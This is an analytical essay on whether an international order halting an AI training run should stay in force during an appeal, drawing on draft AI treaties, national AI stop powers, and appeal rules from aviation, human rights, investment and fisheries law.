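# Whether an International AI Training Halt Stays in Force During an Appeal

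## What it means for an appeal to suspend an AI training halt

Developers train an AI model by processing data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the model's internal values. Several draft treaties would allow an international body to order a developer to stop a training run when the system looks too dangerous. Suppose such a body stops a four-month run in its second month. The developer disputes the finding, its government appeals, and the ruling is a year away. The treaty must specify whether the developer may continue training in the meantime.

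If the developer may keep training during the appeal, it finishes the model in a little over two months, about nine months before the ruling. If it must stop, it waits a year to finish work that needed two more months, even if the order turns out to have been a mistake. The rule for the waiting period therefore settles much of the dispute before the ruling.

No international training halt exists yet, so most of the vocabulary comes from other areas of law. A *halt* is a binding order to stop training an AI system or a class of systems. It is based on a *trigger finding*, the official finding that a system has reached the capability or risk level at which a halt applies. The *halting body* makes that finding and orders the halt. The *reviewing body*, which may be a court, a tribunal or a panel, hears the appeal. An appeal has *suspensive effect* if filing it automatically suspends the contested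 decision until the reviewing body rules. A *stay* suspends a decision temporarily without annulling it, and can come from a judge's order or an automatic rule. Stays are a form of *interim relief*, meaning any temporary order before the final ruling. The International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea call interim relief *provisional measures*.

A treaty could adopt any of three rules:

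- Under automatic suspension, the halt stops binding when the state files its appeal, and binds again only if the reviewing body upholds it.
- Under no suspension, the halt binds until the final ruling.
- Under suspension case by case, the halt binds unless the reviewing body grants a stay.

A reviewing body that decides case by case usually applies a test based on *irreparable harm*, meaning harm that neither the final ruling nor later payment could put right, and the *balance of interests*, which compares the harm from granting interim relief with the harm from refusing it. Its decision can lead to two kinds of error. A *wrongful halt* is one that the reviewing body later finds should not have been ordered. A *wrongful resumption* is training that continues during an appeal although the reviewing body later upholds the halt. To limit the damage from either error, the reviewing body may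 ask a party for *security*, which is money or a guarantee lodged in advance to cover losses if that party's case fails.

### Who would appeal, and against what

The developer has the most obvious reason to appeal, but it probably could not do so in its own name. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft treaty, gives the right to raise a dispute to "any Party", and the parties are states. A company would therefore have to persuade its government to take up the case. The government might decline, or drop the case in exchange for something it wants more. It might also appeal for its own reasons, for instance if the training run is part of a military programme.

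A rival state could also appeal. For example, the halting body might decide after three months that the system is safe and lift the halt, and a rival that thinks this reckless might contest the decision. The same three rules would then have the opposite effect on training, because the decision under appeal is the one that allows it.

| Rule | A state appeals against the halt | A rival state appeals against lifting it |
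|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | Training resumes | Training stays stopped |
| No suspension | Training stays stopped | Training resumes |
| Case by case | Training stays stopped unless the reviewing body grants a stay | Training resumes unless the reviewing body grants a stay |

So automatic suspension does not always favour developers, and drafters who wanted training to stay stopped through every dispute would need a different rule for each kind of appeal. If one state's appeal suspends a halt on a whole class of systems, the drafters must have decided beforehand whether the suspension applies to everyone or only to that state's developers.

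### Why a halt is unlike a fine

A fine is easier to reverse on appeal than a training halt. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model that defies certain orders risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). If a court annulled the fine, the authority could return the money with interest, leaving the company roughly where it would have been without the fine.

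A developer that wins its appeal cannot recover the time it lost to the halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that the leading American models are about seven months ahead of the leading Chinese ones. A wrongful year-long halt on a single American developer would outlast that lead, though the developer would lose much less ground if the halt also bound its competitors. The developer can save the half-trained model and resume from the same point, so it loses time and the cost of idle chips, but not the work it has already done.

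Training that goes ahead is harder to reverse. The finished model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in a file, and an order to delete it works only if every copy can be reached. Scher and colleagues accept that stopping people from using existing models is not feasible once developers have openly released the weights. A developer that deletes the file also keeps whatever its staff learned from the run.

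### The MIRI draft of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computing. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. A Coalition Technical Body would oversee the approved runs under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

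Article IV contains the halt power. If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the Technical Body can order a pause in a training run, or in a class of runs, until it "deems it safe" to proceed. Article IV doesn't define "worrisome". Scher and colleagues defend their numerical caps partly on the ground that numbers avoid disputes over the meaning of words, though they would rather regulate by capability if anyone could predict it before training. Because the pause power relies on an undefined judgment about capability, it would bring back the kind of disputes the caps are meant to avoid.

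Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about how the agreement is working, including possible violations by another party. The complaining party notifies the other, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give clarification within five days. If this does not resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. The Council can share information it holds and have the Technical Body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Once the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

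This procedure fits the four-month run badly because it assumes one state is accusing another, while the state in the example is objecting to an order from the Technical Body. A state could still raise that objection, since the opening words cover any concern about implementation, but there would be no accused state for the 36-hour and five-day deadlines to apply to. Those deadlines cover only the exchange of explanations anyway, and Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's ruling. The listed powers all tighten restrictions. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include a power to lift a halt or to grant interim relief.

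Articles XI and XII do not say whether a contested restriction binds during an appeal, and neither do Articles III and IV, which cover the institutions and the halt power. The better reading is probably that the halt binds. Under Article IV, its end depends on the Technical Body's own judgement of safety, and nothing in Article XI displaces that judgement while a complaint is pending. The draft's purpose also supports this reading, because international lawyers interpret unclear treaty terms in the light of a treaty's purpose. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes that purpose as reducing the risk of human extinction "stably and verifiably". But this reading is an inference, and a government with a half-finished model would have strong reason to argue the opposite.

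Whether an appeal suspends a halt might hardly matter to the United States and China. Article III lets each member of the Executive Council veto the Technical Body's decisions, so as worded, the United States could cancel a halt on an American run without any appeal, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. Either could also block a decision to let the other's run resume. Neither Article III nor Article XI makes a Council member stand aside when its own developer is the subject. Every other state would have to go through Article XI and then persuade a Council that takes its own initiatives by consensus. If the members disagreed about lifting the halt, it would stay in force. The draft puts a thirty-day limit on urgent changes to the thresholds, but no such limit on an order to pause a run.

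Scher and colleagues took much of Article XI from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention gives states ten days to answer a request for clarification. The draft halves this because "digital developments" spread so fast, and Scher and colleagues say even five days may be too long. Their own figures suggest they are right to worry. They calculate that sixteen H100s, standard Nvidia chips for AI work, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. If the work divided evenly, 1,600 of these chips would reach the 10^24 ceiling in the same time. A developer with that many chips could complete most of the largest permitted run while its government was still waiting for the first clarification. The borrowed rules are also meant for settling disputes between states that suspect one another of violations, with serious cases referred to the United Nations. A regulated party contesting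 a regulator's order is a different kind of dispute, which may be why the question of suspensive effect never came up.

The gap matters more here than in most treaties because Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and there must be credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies states should first try steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council reviews each action, but Article XII does not require its approval or bar action while a dispute under Article XI is open.

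If the appeal suspends the halt, the developer in the four-month run is training lawfully, and a strike on its data centre is much harder to justify. If the halt still binds, a rival can call the same training a violation of Article IV, and it needs only credible evidence that the aim is superintelligence. If the treaty has no rule on this, each government can pick the reading that suits it, at a time when one of them may be considering force. Scher and colleagues hope that their timetable is fast enough for states to wait for rulings before acting, but they concede that no agreement can hold back a state that believes its security requires action. A companion version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a similar passage. The stated aim of the dispute process in its *Article I* is "to minimize unnecessary Protective Actions".

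*Article III* of that companion version also creates a Conference of the Parties, in which every member state sits and which considers compliance matters that the Executive Council reports to it. The November 2025 text has only the Council and the Technical Body, so it lacks the one forum that might have grown into a body that hears appeals. It would be unfair to read too much into any of this, since *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the website version an illustrative example and says its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

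### Other proposals

Like the MIRI draft, the earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves the point open. It set the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and committed states to emergency plans for stopping a training run before or just after it exceeded that ceiling. Under Article XII, states settle disagreements about the treaty through consultation and negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty provides no court, no deadline and no rule on whether a halt stays in force during a dispute. The omission does less harm there because each government would have stopped the runs on its own territory, and disputes would mostly have been about whether operations had been counted correctly.

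Capability findings are easier to challenge. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, examine every model above a computing threshold. If they find an unacceptable risk, the member states must make sure that development stops. The recommendations include no appeal and no dispute clause. The paper also acknowledges that the tests are weak. Results can change significantly with the wording of a prompt, and the UK institute does not regard its own evaluations as able to certify that a system is safe. A developer's lawyers would start with these weaknesses. Because the states would enforce the finding, an appeal might well go to a national court with its own rule on suspension. One developer's halt could then stay in force during an appeal while another's, based on the same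 test result, is suspended.

Finke's paper comes closest to the subject because it is about how restrictions end. He surveys existing treaties and recommends a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. He proposes no clause on appeals or on suspending a contested restriction, but he recommends a right to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. A government facing a year-long appeal could get out sooner this way. If it gave notice on the day of the halt, it would leave the treaty about eight months before the ruling.

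But a withdrawal can itself be disputed. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke notes that many other members do not recognise the withdrawal and that the United States counts the country as in violation. Whether obligations continue during such a dispute is similar to the question of whether a halt stays in force during an appeal, but Finke says that how to handle contested withdrawals is beyond his scope.

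Governments have not gone as far as these drafts. The Tribune column *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* describes a September 2026 declaration initially signed by 22 political leaders. The signatories asked the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Convening states falls far short of ordering a halt. The United States and China did not sign, and at their summit that month they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

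### Binding stop powers in current AI law

National law has gone further than the treaty proposals, but not on training. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international texts, technical standards and company policies. Seven of them contain a binding requirement to stop something.

| Instrument | Stop power or duty |
|---|---|
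| EU AI Act | The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model; high-risk systems need a means for human overseers to interrupt them |
| California AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee has disabled the system's ability to disclose that content is AI-generated |
| China, Interim Measures (2023) | Regulators can order a generative AI service to stop if the provider refuses to correct violations |
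| China, Human-like Interactive Measures (2026) | A provider must limit or stop its service on discovering a major security threat |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of central agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | The minister can order an operator to end a violation after an investigation |
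| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | State agencies can require a temporary stop or a recall after a serious incident |

Only three of the seven, the EU Act, the older Korean Act and the Vietnamese law, provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. Among the forty, the policies of three AI companies and the commitments developers made at Seoul in 2024 include promises to hold back the development of a model, but none of these is binding. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill, and the directive of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model was an export-control measure, so neither is an exception.

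Perez counted only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI and left out general enforcement remedies, so a court might still stop a training run under some other law. Several of the statutes he counted are not yet in force. Within those limits, no binding AI rule in his survey is aimed at training, so there is no established practice on what happens to a training halt during an appeal.

The Korean shutdown power comes closest to having a built-in objection. A company that receives the request must comply unless it has "good cause" to refuse, so it can contest the order just when the order is supposed to take effect. Perez finds it hard to see how the power could meet a real emergency, because it lies with the head of every central agency and no dedicated institution supports it. He also found that none of the forty instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve,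 or when operation may resume. The last omission matters for appeals because a stay of a halt permits operation to resume before the dispute is over.

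## Automatic suspension when an appeal is filed

The best argument for automatic suspension comes from deportation law. If a government deports a man to a country where the police will torture him, a ruling in his favour six months later comes too late, so his appeal protects him only if the government has to wait for the result.

The European Court of Human Rights turned this argument into a legal requirement in *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007). Asebeha Gebremedhin, an Eritrean press photographer, asked for asylum at Charles de Gaulle airport in summer 2005. On 6 July the interior ministry refused him entry and ordered his removal to Eritrea or any other country that would admit him. He could ask an administrative judge for an urgent order, and the judge had 48 hours to rule, but French law allowed the police to remove him before the judge ruled. The judge turned him down on 8 July. A week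 later the European Court asked France not to send him to Eritrea while the Court considered his case. France then let him in, and in November it recognised him as a refugee.

The Court found that France had denied him an effective remedy. Torture does irreversible damage, so a person with a real reason to fear it must have an appeal that automatically suspends removal. France had argued that in practice its officials waited for the judge's ruling. The Court had already rejected a similar argument in *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002), because a remedy must be guaranteed and officials can drop a practice at any time. France changed its law in November 2007. Asylum seekers refused at the border got 48 hours to appeal, the court got 72 hours to rule, and the police had to wait for the ruling. With deadlines that short, automatic suspension placed little burden on the French state. EU asylum law has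 since made exceptions to automatic suspension.

The Court has kept the requirement narrow. In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), French officials in Guiana deported a Brazilian man less than an hour after he filed his challenge. He complained that they had cut him off from his family, but did not claim that he faced torture. The Court ruled for him because no judge had properly examined his case before the deportation. But it also held that an appeal based on family life does not need to suspend deportation automatically. Permanent loss was therefore not enough to require automatic suspension unless the harm was also of the gravest kind.

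### Whether the argument carries over to AI training

Automatic suspension works for deportation because nobody can undo the torture of a man who was deported before his appeal succeeded, whereas a state that waits and wins can still deport him later.

Wrongly suspending a training halt is harder to undo than wrongly enforcing one. A developer that waits and then wins its appeal can resume the run, but if it finishes training and then loses, no ruling can untrain the model. The reasoning in *Gebremedhin* therefore favours keeping the halt in force during an appeal, even though the case itself required automatic suspension.

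Lost time is irreversible too, and a company halted on its own could lose its lead for good. But the European Court did not require automatic suspension for every permanent loss, and losing a commercial lead seems much closer to the family-life cases than to torture. A government whose military rival kept training during the halt would have a better argument for suspension, because it could argue that its security was also at stake. That argument is stronger against a halt on one country's developer than against a halt that binds everyone.

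A developer could also object that a finished model is only a problem if it is dangerous, which is still in dispute. That is a fair point, but the danger to Gebremedhin was in dispute as well. He needed only an arguable claim that Eritrea would torture him, not proof, to benefit from the suspension. If an arguable risk of irreversible harm is enough to stop a deportation, it's hard to see why a reasoned trigger finding by a body with access to the system should count for less.

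The deportation argument does support automatic suspension in two situations that a treaty might easily overlook. The first is an order to destroy something. A halting body might tell a developer to stop training and also to delete the half-trained model. Deletion is as final for the developer as removal was for the asylum seeker, so an appeal could reasonably suspend the order to delete while the order to stop remains binding. The second is a decision to lift a halt. Suspending that decision keeps training stopped, and a later ruling can still allow it to resume.

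### Article 86 of the Chicago Convention

The best-known automatic suspension in an international treaty is in the Chicago Convention of 1944, which set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil flight. ICAO's Council of member states decides disputes about the treaty. Under Article 84, a state that loses has sixty days to appeal, either to an arbitral tribunal or to what is now the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

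Article 86, in the text that ICAO publishes, has different rules for two groups of decisions. If the Council has decided whether an international airline "is operating in conformity with" the Convention, its decision stays in effect during the appeal unless the Council chooses otherwise. An appeal against a decision on "any other matter" suspends that decision until the court or tribunal has ruled. The Council's power to choose otherwise appears only in the sentence about airlines, so the text gives it no power to keep any other decision in force during an appeal, however urgent that decision is.

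Drafters of an AI treaty who want to copy Article 86 must therefore first decide which group a training halt belongs to. Formally, the dispute would be between a state and an international body, or between two states, which suggests the second group, where an appeal would suspend the halt. In substance, though, a developer has more in common with an airline. Both are companies whose technical activities are restricted by international rules, and in both cases the question is whether the company may continue those activities during an appeal. On that comparison, Article 86 is a precedent for leaving a halt in force, even though it is the most famous example of automatic suspension.

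The precedent is weaker than it looks. Under Article 87, states must close their airspace to an airline that the Council has found not to be conforming to a "final decision" rendered under Article 86. The natural reading is that this duty begins only after the appeal is over or the time for appealing has passed. Until then, the finding against the airline would stay in effect, but other states would have no duty to keep its aircraft out. A training halt that stayed in force during an appeal but carried no sanction until the final ruling would do little to stop a training run.

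The other reason is that the airline rule has never been tested on appeal. Before 2025 the Council had never decided the merits of a dispute between states, so no such dispute had produced an airline decision for a court to review. Everything known about how Article 86 works in practice comes from its other half.

An appeal to arbitrators instead of the ICJ could make the suspension even longer. Under Article 85, if the parties cannot agree on a tribunal, each state has three months from the date of the appeal to name an arbitrator. The arbitrators then have thirty days to agree on an umpire. The decision under appeal could therefore be suspended for about four months before the tribunal exists, which is as long as the whole training run in the opening example.

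### Qatar's case against its neighbours

On 5 June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar and barred Qatari-registered aircraft from their airports and airspace. Qatar brought a case against them before the ICAO Council on 30 October. The four states raised two preliminary objections, which are arguments that the Council should not hear the case. They said that the real dispute was about other matters, including Qatar's alleged breaches of regional security agreements, and that Qatar had not tried to negotiate first. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020), the Council rejected the objections on 29 June 2018 by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions.

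The four states appealed five days later. The full judgment, ICJ's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2020), sets out the timetable. One side had until December 2018 to file its written arguments, and the other had until May 2019. Hearings opened in December 2019. On 14 July 2020, two years and ten days after the appeal was filed, the Court rejected every ground of appeal.

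Under the Council's rules, a preliminary objection pauses work on the merits until the Council has dealt with it, so that work stopped when the four states objected in March 2018. The Council's decision of June 2018 would have restarted it, but the appeal suspended that decision, so the Council could not go on to consider whether the airspace closures were lawful. The closures remained in place because no one had yet ruled on them. The four states reopened their borders under a political settlement in January 2021, and the Council never ruled on Qatar's complaint.

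Article 86 thus suspended the losing side's duty to obey and also stopped the Council from moving to the next stage, even though the appeal was about jurisdiction. In 1972, in a dispute between India and Pakistan, the Court had decided that states can appeal against the Council's rulings on its own jurisdiction as well as against its final decisions. Iran filed an appeal of this kind in 2025, in a case that Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had brought against it over the use of weapons against a civil aircraft. The Council sent out its ruling on Iran's preliminary objection with a letter dated 11 April, and Iran's appeal is dated 17 April (ICJ, 2025).

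A state could dispute many preliminary points before a training halt, such as whether the treaty covers its kind of system, whether the halting body followed its own procedure, or whether inspectors had a right to the test results. If it could appeal every ruling on these points, and every appeal suspended the ruling, it could delay a halt before anyone had ordered one. A treaty with automatic suspension would at least have to limit suspension to appeals against the halt itself and have the reviewing body hear all the preliminary points as part of that appeal.

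The Qatar case also suggests why a treaty might provide for automatic suspension. The members of the ICAO Council are states, and their delegates follow instructions from home. The ICJ observed that the power to settle disputes does not turn the Council into a "judicial institution in the proper sense of that term". The Council's handling of Qatar's case was also unimpressive. *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2021), a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports the four states' complaints that the Council had voted by secret ballot without deliberating and had given no reasons, although its rules require them. The Court held that none of this had made the procedure fundamentally unjust, but remarked that it could review future decisions better if the Council explained them.

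When a political body makes the first decision without giving reasons, it makes sense to delay that decision until a court has reviewed it. This is probably the best argument for automatically suspending a training halt, but its strength depends on who orders the halt. In the MIRI draft, technical staff would order it, which weakens the argument, but the Executive Council above them consists of states with their own AI programmes, which strengthens it. A less drastic remedy than automatic suspension would be a treaty requirement that the halting body publish its reasons and evidence with the halt. A reviewing body could then decide within days whether the halt looked defensible.

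### Russia's appeal over flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in March 2022. *Vliegramp MH17* (Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025), the Dutch foreign minister's account to parliament, reports that on 12 May 2025 the Council found, by 22 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Nine days later the Council decided unanimously that the parties must immediately start negotiating in good faith about the legal consequences. It adopted the written decision on 30 June and notified the parties on 25 July. This was the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute.

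Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, five days before the deadline. Until then the decision had been in effect, and Australia and the Netherlands had already called on Russia to begin the talks. The appeal automatically suspended the decision, and with it Russia's obligation to begin talks. The second half of Article 86 applied because the decision concerned a state's use of force, not an airline's compliance. No judge had to consider the merits of Russia's arguments or how the delay would affect the families.

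Russia's conduct did not affect the suspension either. It had withdrawn from the Council proceedings in June 2024 and did not attend the hearings on the merits. A reviewing body with discretion might have held that against it, but Article 86 gives a state that boycotts the hearings the same suspension as one that takes part in good faith. If an AI treaty worked like this, a government could refuse to let inspectors examine a training run, lose by default, and then suspend the halt by filing an appeal.

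Russia's appeal is broad, so a quick ruling is unlikely. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, Russia argues first that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict, so the Council had no power to hear the case. If that fails, Russia disputes the standard of proof, the handling of the evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the extent of the Council's powers. The first argument relies on Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in war. The legal scholar Luciano Pezzano argues that a state cannot rely on Article 89 in a war it started by aggression, though he concedes that this would be hard to apply to the fighting of 2014. Russia benefits from the suspension until the Court decides, even if its arguments are wrong. A government appealing against a halt on a military training run could similarly argue that the treaty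 never covered military work, and could continue training while the judges considered the argument.

Russia filed its main written argument, called a memorial, on 29 June 2026, according to a foreign ministry announcement in TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. A few days earlier, the ministry's legal director said in РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026) that Australia and the Netherlands would respond in writing, followed by an oral stage that he expected to be long. The latest report, from the Russian agency ПРАЙМ, is *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (5 November 2026). In it, the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the Council's decision "frozen" and said that the case had moved on to the merits. She speaks for one of the parties, but Article 86 does suspend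 the decision during the appeal.

By then the suspension had lasted more than thirteen months. An appeal as long as the one in Qatar's case would run until about the end of September 2027, and this one could well take longer. Quazi Omar Foysal's *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (2025) points out that the other ICJ proceedings about Council decisions concerned preliminary questions, while this one reaches the merits. The judges must therefore deal with disputed evidence about a missile launch as well as points of law. An appeal against a trigger finding would also involve disputed evidence, since the parties would disagree about what the tests had shown.

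The suspension may also affect a case in another court. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17, in a judgment that allows no appeal. But according to the Dutch minister, the court put off deciding on compensation, partly because it had to take account of whatever followed from the Council's decision. Russia's appeal has now suspended the Council's decision, so the families may have to wait longer for both the Council and the court.

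The delay is painful for them, but a court can still order Russia to pay at the end of it. Article 86 has worked tolerably in the two appeals, mostly because neither Council decision was meant to stop something that would be complete before the judges ruled. One decision allowed a case to proceed, and the other found a past breach and ordered talks. American law suspends ordinary orders against aviation licences on appeal but makes an exception for emergencies. Article 86 has no such exception outside the airline rule.

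### A stay that lasts until someone rules on it

Investment arbitration has a weaker form of automatic suspension. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, administers cases in which foreign investors sue states. A party that loses can ask a three-member committee to annul the award. If the party also requests a stay in its application, enforcement stops immediately under Article 52(5) of the ICSID Convention, but only until the committee rules on that request. The committee can then continue the stay if it thinks the circumstances require it, or let it end.

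This arrangement separates two decisions that Article 86 combines. The applicant gets immediate protection without having to justify it, but needs a reason for that protection to continue through the rest of the proceedings. Under the arbitration rules that ICSID used until 2022, either party could require the committee to rule within thirty days of its formation, and the stay lapsed unless the committee extended it. Early committees usually extended it. Later committees have disagreed about whether extension should be the norm, and some have ended stays or attached conditions to them.

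*Sempra v. Argentina* shows how long a provisional stay can last. In 2007 an ICSID tribunal ordered Argentina to pay Sempra, an American energy company, about $128 million. Argentina applied for annulment in January 2008 and asked for a stay, which took effect automatically. The annulment committee did not rule on the request until March 2009, a little over thirteen months later. It agreed to continue the stay if Argentina paid $75 million into escrow. Argentina did not pay, and the committee ended the stay in August 2009. The committee annulled the award in June 2010.

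So the committee had exposed Argentina to enforcement of an award that it struck down less than a year later. Judges who rule on a stay before hearing the whole case will sometimes make this mistake. In *Sempra* it would have been fairly easy to repair, since the company could have been ordered to return any money it had collected. With a training halt, judges could make the same mistake by ending the stay and later finding that the halt was wrong, in which case the developer would have lost time. They could also continue the stay and later uphold the halt, by which time the model may be finished.

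ICSID and the ICJ also differ in the scope of their review, which affects how much suspension makes sense. The ICJ asks whether the Council's decision was correct. An ICSID committee cannot correct ordinary mistakes of fact or law, and can annul only for serious defects, such as corruption, a tribunal that clearly exceeded its powers, or a failure to give reasons. The narrower the review, the less likely a suspended decision is to be found wrong. An AI treaty might allow appeals only on procedure, because judges could not realistically redo the technical tests. It would then be odd to let training continue because of an appeal that doesn't dispute the danger.

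### Objecting and adopting an equivalent measure

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) limits fishing on the high seas from Australia to South America. Under Article 17 of its convention, a member can object to a decision within sixty days of receiving notice. The part it objects to then does not bind that member, but the whole decision still binds all the others. Many older fisheries treaties had no further step after an objection, so a state could escape a quota just by objecting.

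The SPRFMO convention lets a state object to a decision only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against that state or is inconsistent with the convention or other relevant international law. The objecting state must give its grounds and, at the same time, adopt alternative measures that are equivalent in effect to the decision and apply from the same date. An independent panel then reviews both the objection and the alternative measures.

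Russia was the first to use the procedure, in April 2013. The organisation had set a limit for that year's catch of jack mackerel, a heavily overfished species, and had divided it among its members, giving Russia none. Russia objected and set its own quota. The panel reported on 5 July, about eleven weeks later. It agreed that the decision unjustifiably discriminated against Russia, but found that the Russian quota was not equivalent, because adding it to the existing quotas would have raised the total catch. It recommended a different measure that would have let Russian vessels fish without breaking the overall limit.

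The panel therefore agreed with Russia that the decision was unfair, but did not give Russia its quota. It protected the decision's purpose, limiting the total catch, while it looked for a fairer way to achieve it. Article 86 has no similar protection, because an appeal suspends the decision and nothing replaces it until the judges rule.

The idea transfers to AI only in part. Fish stocks allow for substitutes because one fleet can catch the fish that another leaves in the sea. A halt on a particular training run is meant to stop a particular system from becoming more capable, and training it more slowly or on fewer chips only postpones the same result. Finishing the run in a sealed data centre might count as equivalent if the halting body was worried about theft or public release, but not if it was worried about what the system could do during training or about the finished model existing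 at all. Before a state could offer an equivalent, the halting body would have to say exactly which danger the halt was meant to prevent, and the MIRI draft does not require that.

The two grounds would also have to change. A developer would most likely complain that the trigger finding is wrong, because the tests were badly run or the system cannot do what the halting body claims. That complaint does not allege discrimination or, in any obvious way, a breach of the treaty. The SPRFMO grounds would fit a dispute in which the halting body stops an American run but allows an equally capable Chinese one to continue. Under the panel's approach to the Russian quota, the remedy would be to treat both runs alike without adding to the danger, most likely by stopping the Chinese run as well.

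### The four-month run under each rule

The developer in the opening example has a little over two months of training left, and the ruling is a year away. In the scenario used for the table, the developer's government appeals on the day of the halt, and training resumes whenever the rules allow.

| Rule | What the developer may do | State of the run when the ruling comes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86, "any other matter" | Train from the day of the appeal | Finished almost ten months earlier |
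| Article 86, airline rule | Nothing, unless the halting body itself suspends the halt | About half done |
| ICSID, request for a stay refused after 30 days | Train for 30 days, then stop | About three-quarters done |
| ICSID, request undecided for as long as in *Sempra* | Train from the day of the appeal | Finished almost ten months earlier |
| SPRFMO | Train only if the alternative measure is equivalent to the halt | About half done, unless a safe equivalent exists |

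If filing an appeal automatically suspends the halt, the appeal decides the case in practice. The reviewing body could uphold the halt a year later, but the training would already be finished. A hopeless appeal would suspend the halt for as long as a strong one, so a government would have an obvious incentive to file. Automatic suspension could work if the reviewing body had to rule within 72 hours, as French courts did in border asylum cases after 2007, because that is only about 2.5% of a four-month run. But a judge can question an asylum seeker in an afternoon, and nobody has shown that a panel could review a contested capability finding in three days.

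The ICSID rule's usefulness depends on its deadline. Thirty days would let the developer complete about a quarter of the training run, perhaps more. If it could double its chips for that month, and training sped up in proportion, it could come close to finishing. A drafter who wanted a provisional stay of the halt would have to count the days from the filing of the appeal, because ICSID's thirty days began only once a committee existed, and would also want to bar the developer from adding chips in the meantime. Even then, the stay would allow training before anyone independent had looked at the evidence. The drafter could avoid this by making the halt binding from the first day and giving the reviewing body a few days to decide whether to suspend it.

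Under the SPRFMO timetable, a halt would come too late even if no state objected, because the fisheries body's ordinary decisions become binding only ninety days after notice and the developer would finish training in about sixty-five. Even if the halt took effect at once, a review as long as the eleven-week one in 2013 would end after the developer could have finished. The result would then depend on what the developer did during the review, and the convention lets the objecting state judge first whether its alternative measure is equivalent to the one it rejects. In 2013 Russia judged that its own quota was equivalent, and the review panel disagreed. An AI treaty could also require an objecting state to offer an equivalent measure, but keep the halt binding until the panel had approved one.

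## How contested measures continue in WTO disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) seems at first to take the opposite approach to Article 86. When one government challenges another's tariff, the tariff stays in force until the case is over, and often for months afterwards. But if the government that imposed the tariff loses and appeals, its appeal suspends the ruling. Both rules help the defending government, but a training halt would stay in force during an appeal if it were treated like the tariff and not if it were treated like the ruling.

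Both rules come from the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), the WTO agreement on how members bring cases against each other. The two governments first hold talks, called consultations. If the talks fail, a panel, usually of three trade specialists, hears the case and writes a report. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. A report becomes binding only when the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), a committee of all WTO members, adopts it.

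### Tariffs and bans during the case

The United States is still collecting duties that Brazil has begun to challenge at the WTO. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States charges an extra 25% on most Brazilian products, and a further 12.5% because of allegations about forced labour. Consultations on 25 September 2026 did not settle the dispute. Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November, and the United States objected. A defending state can block a panel only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again at a later meeting.

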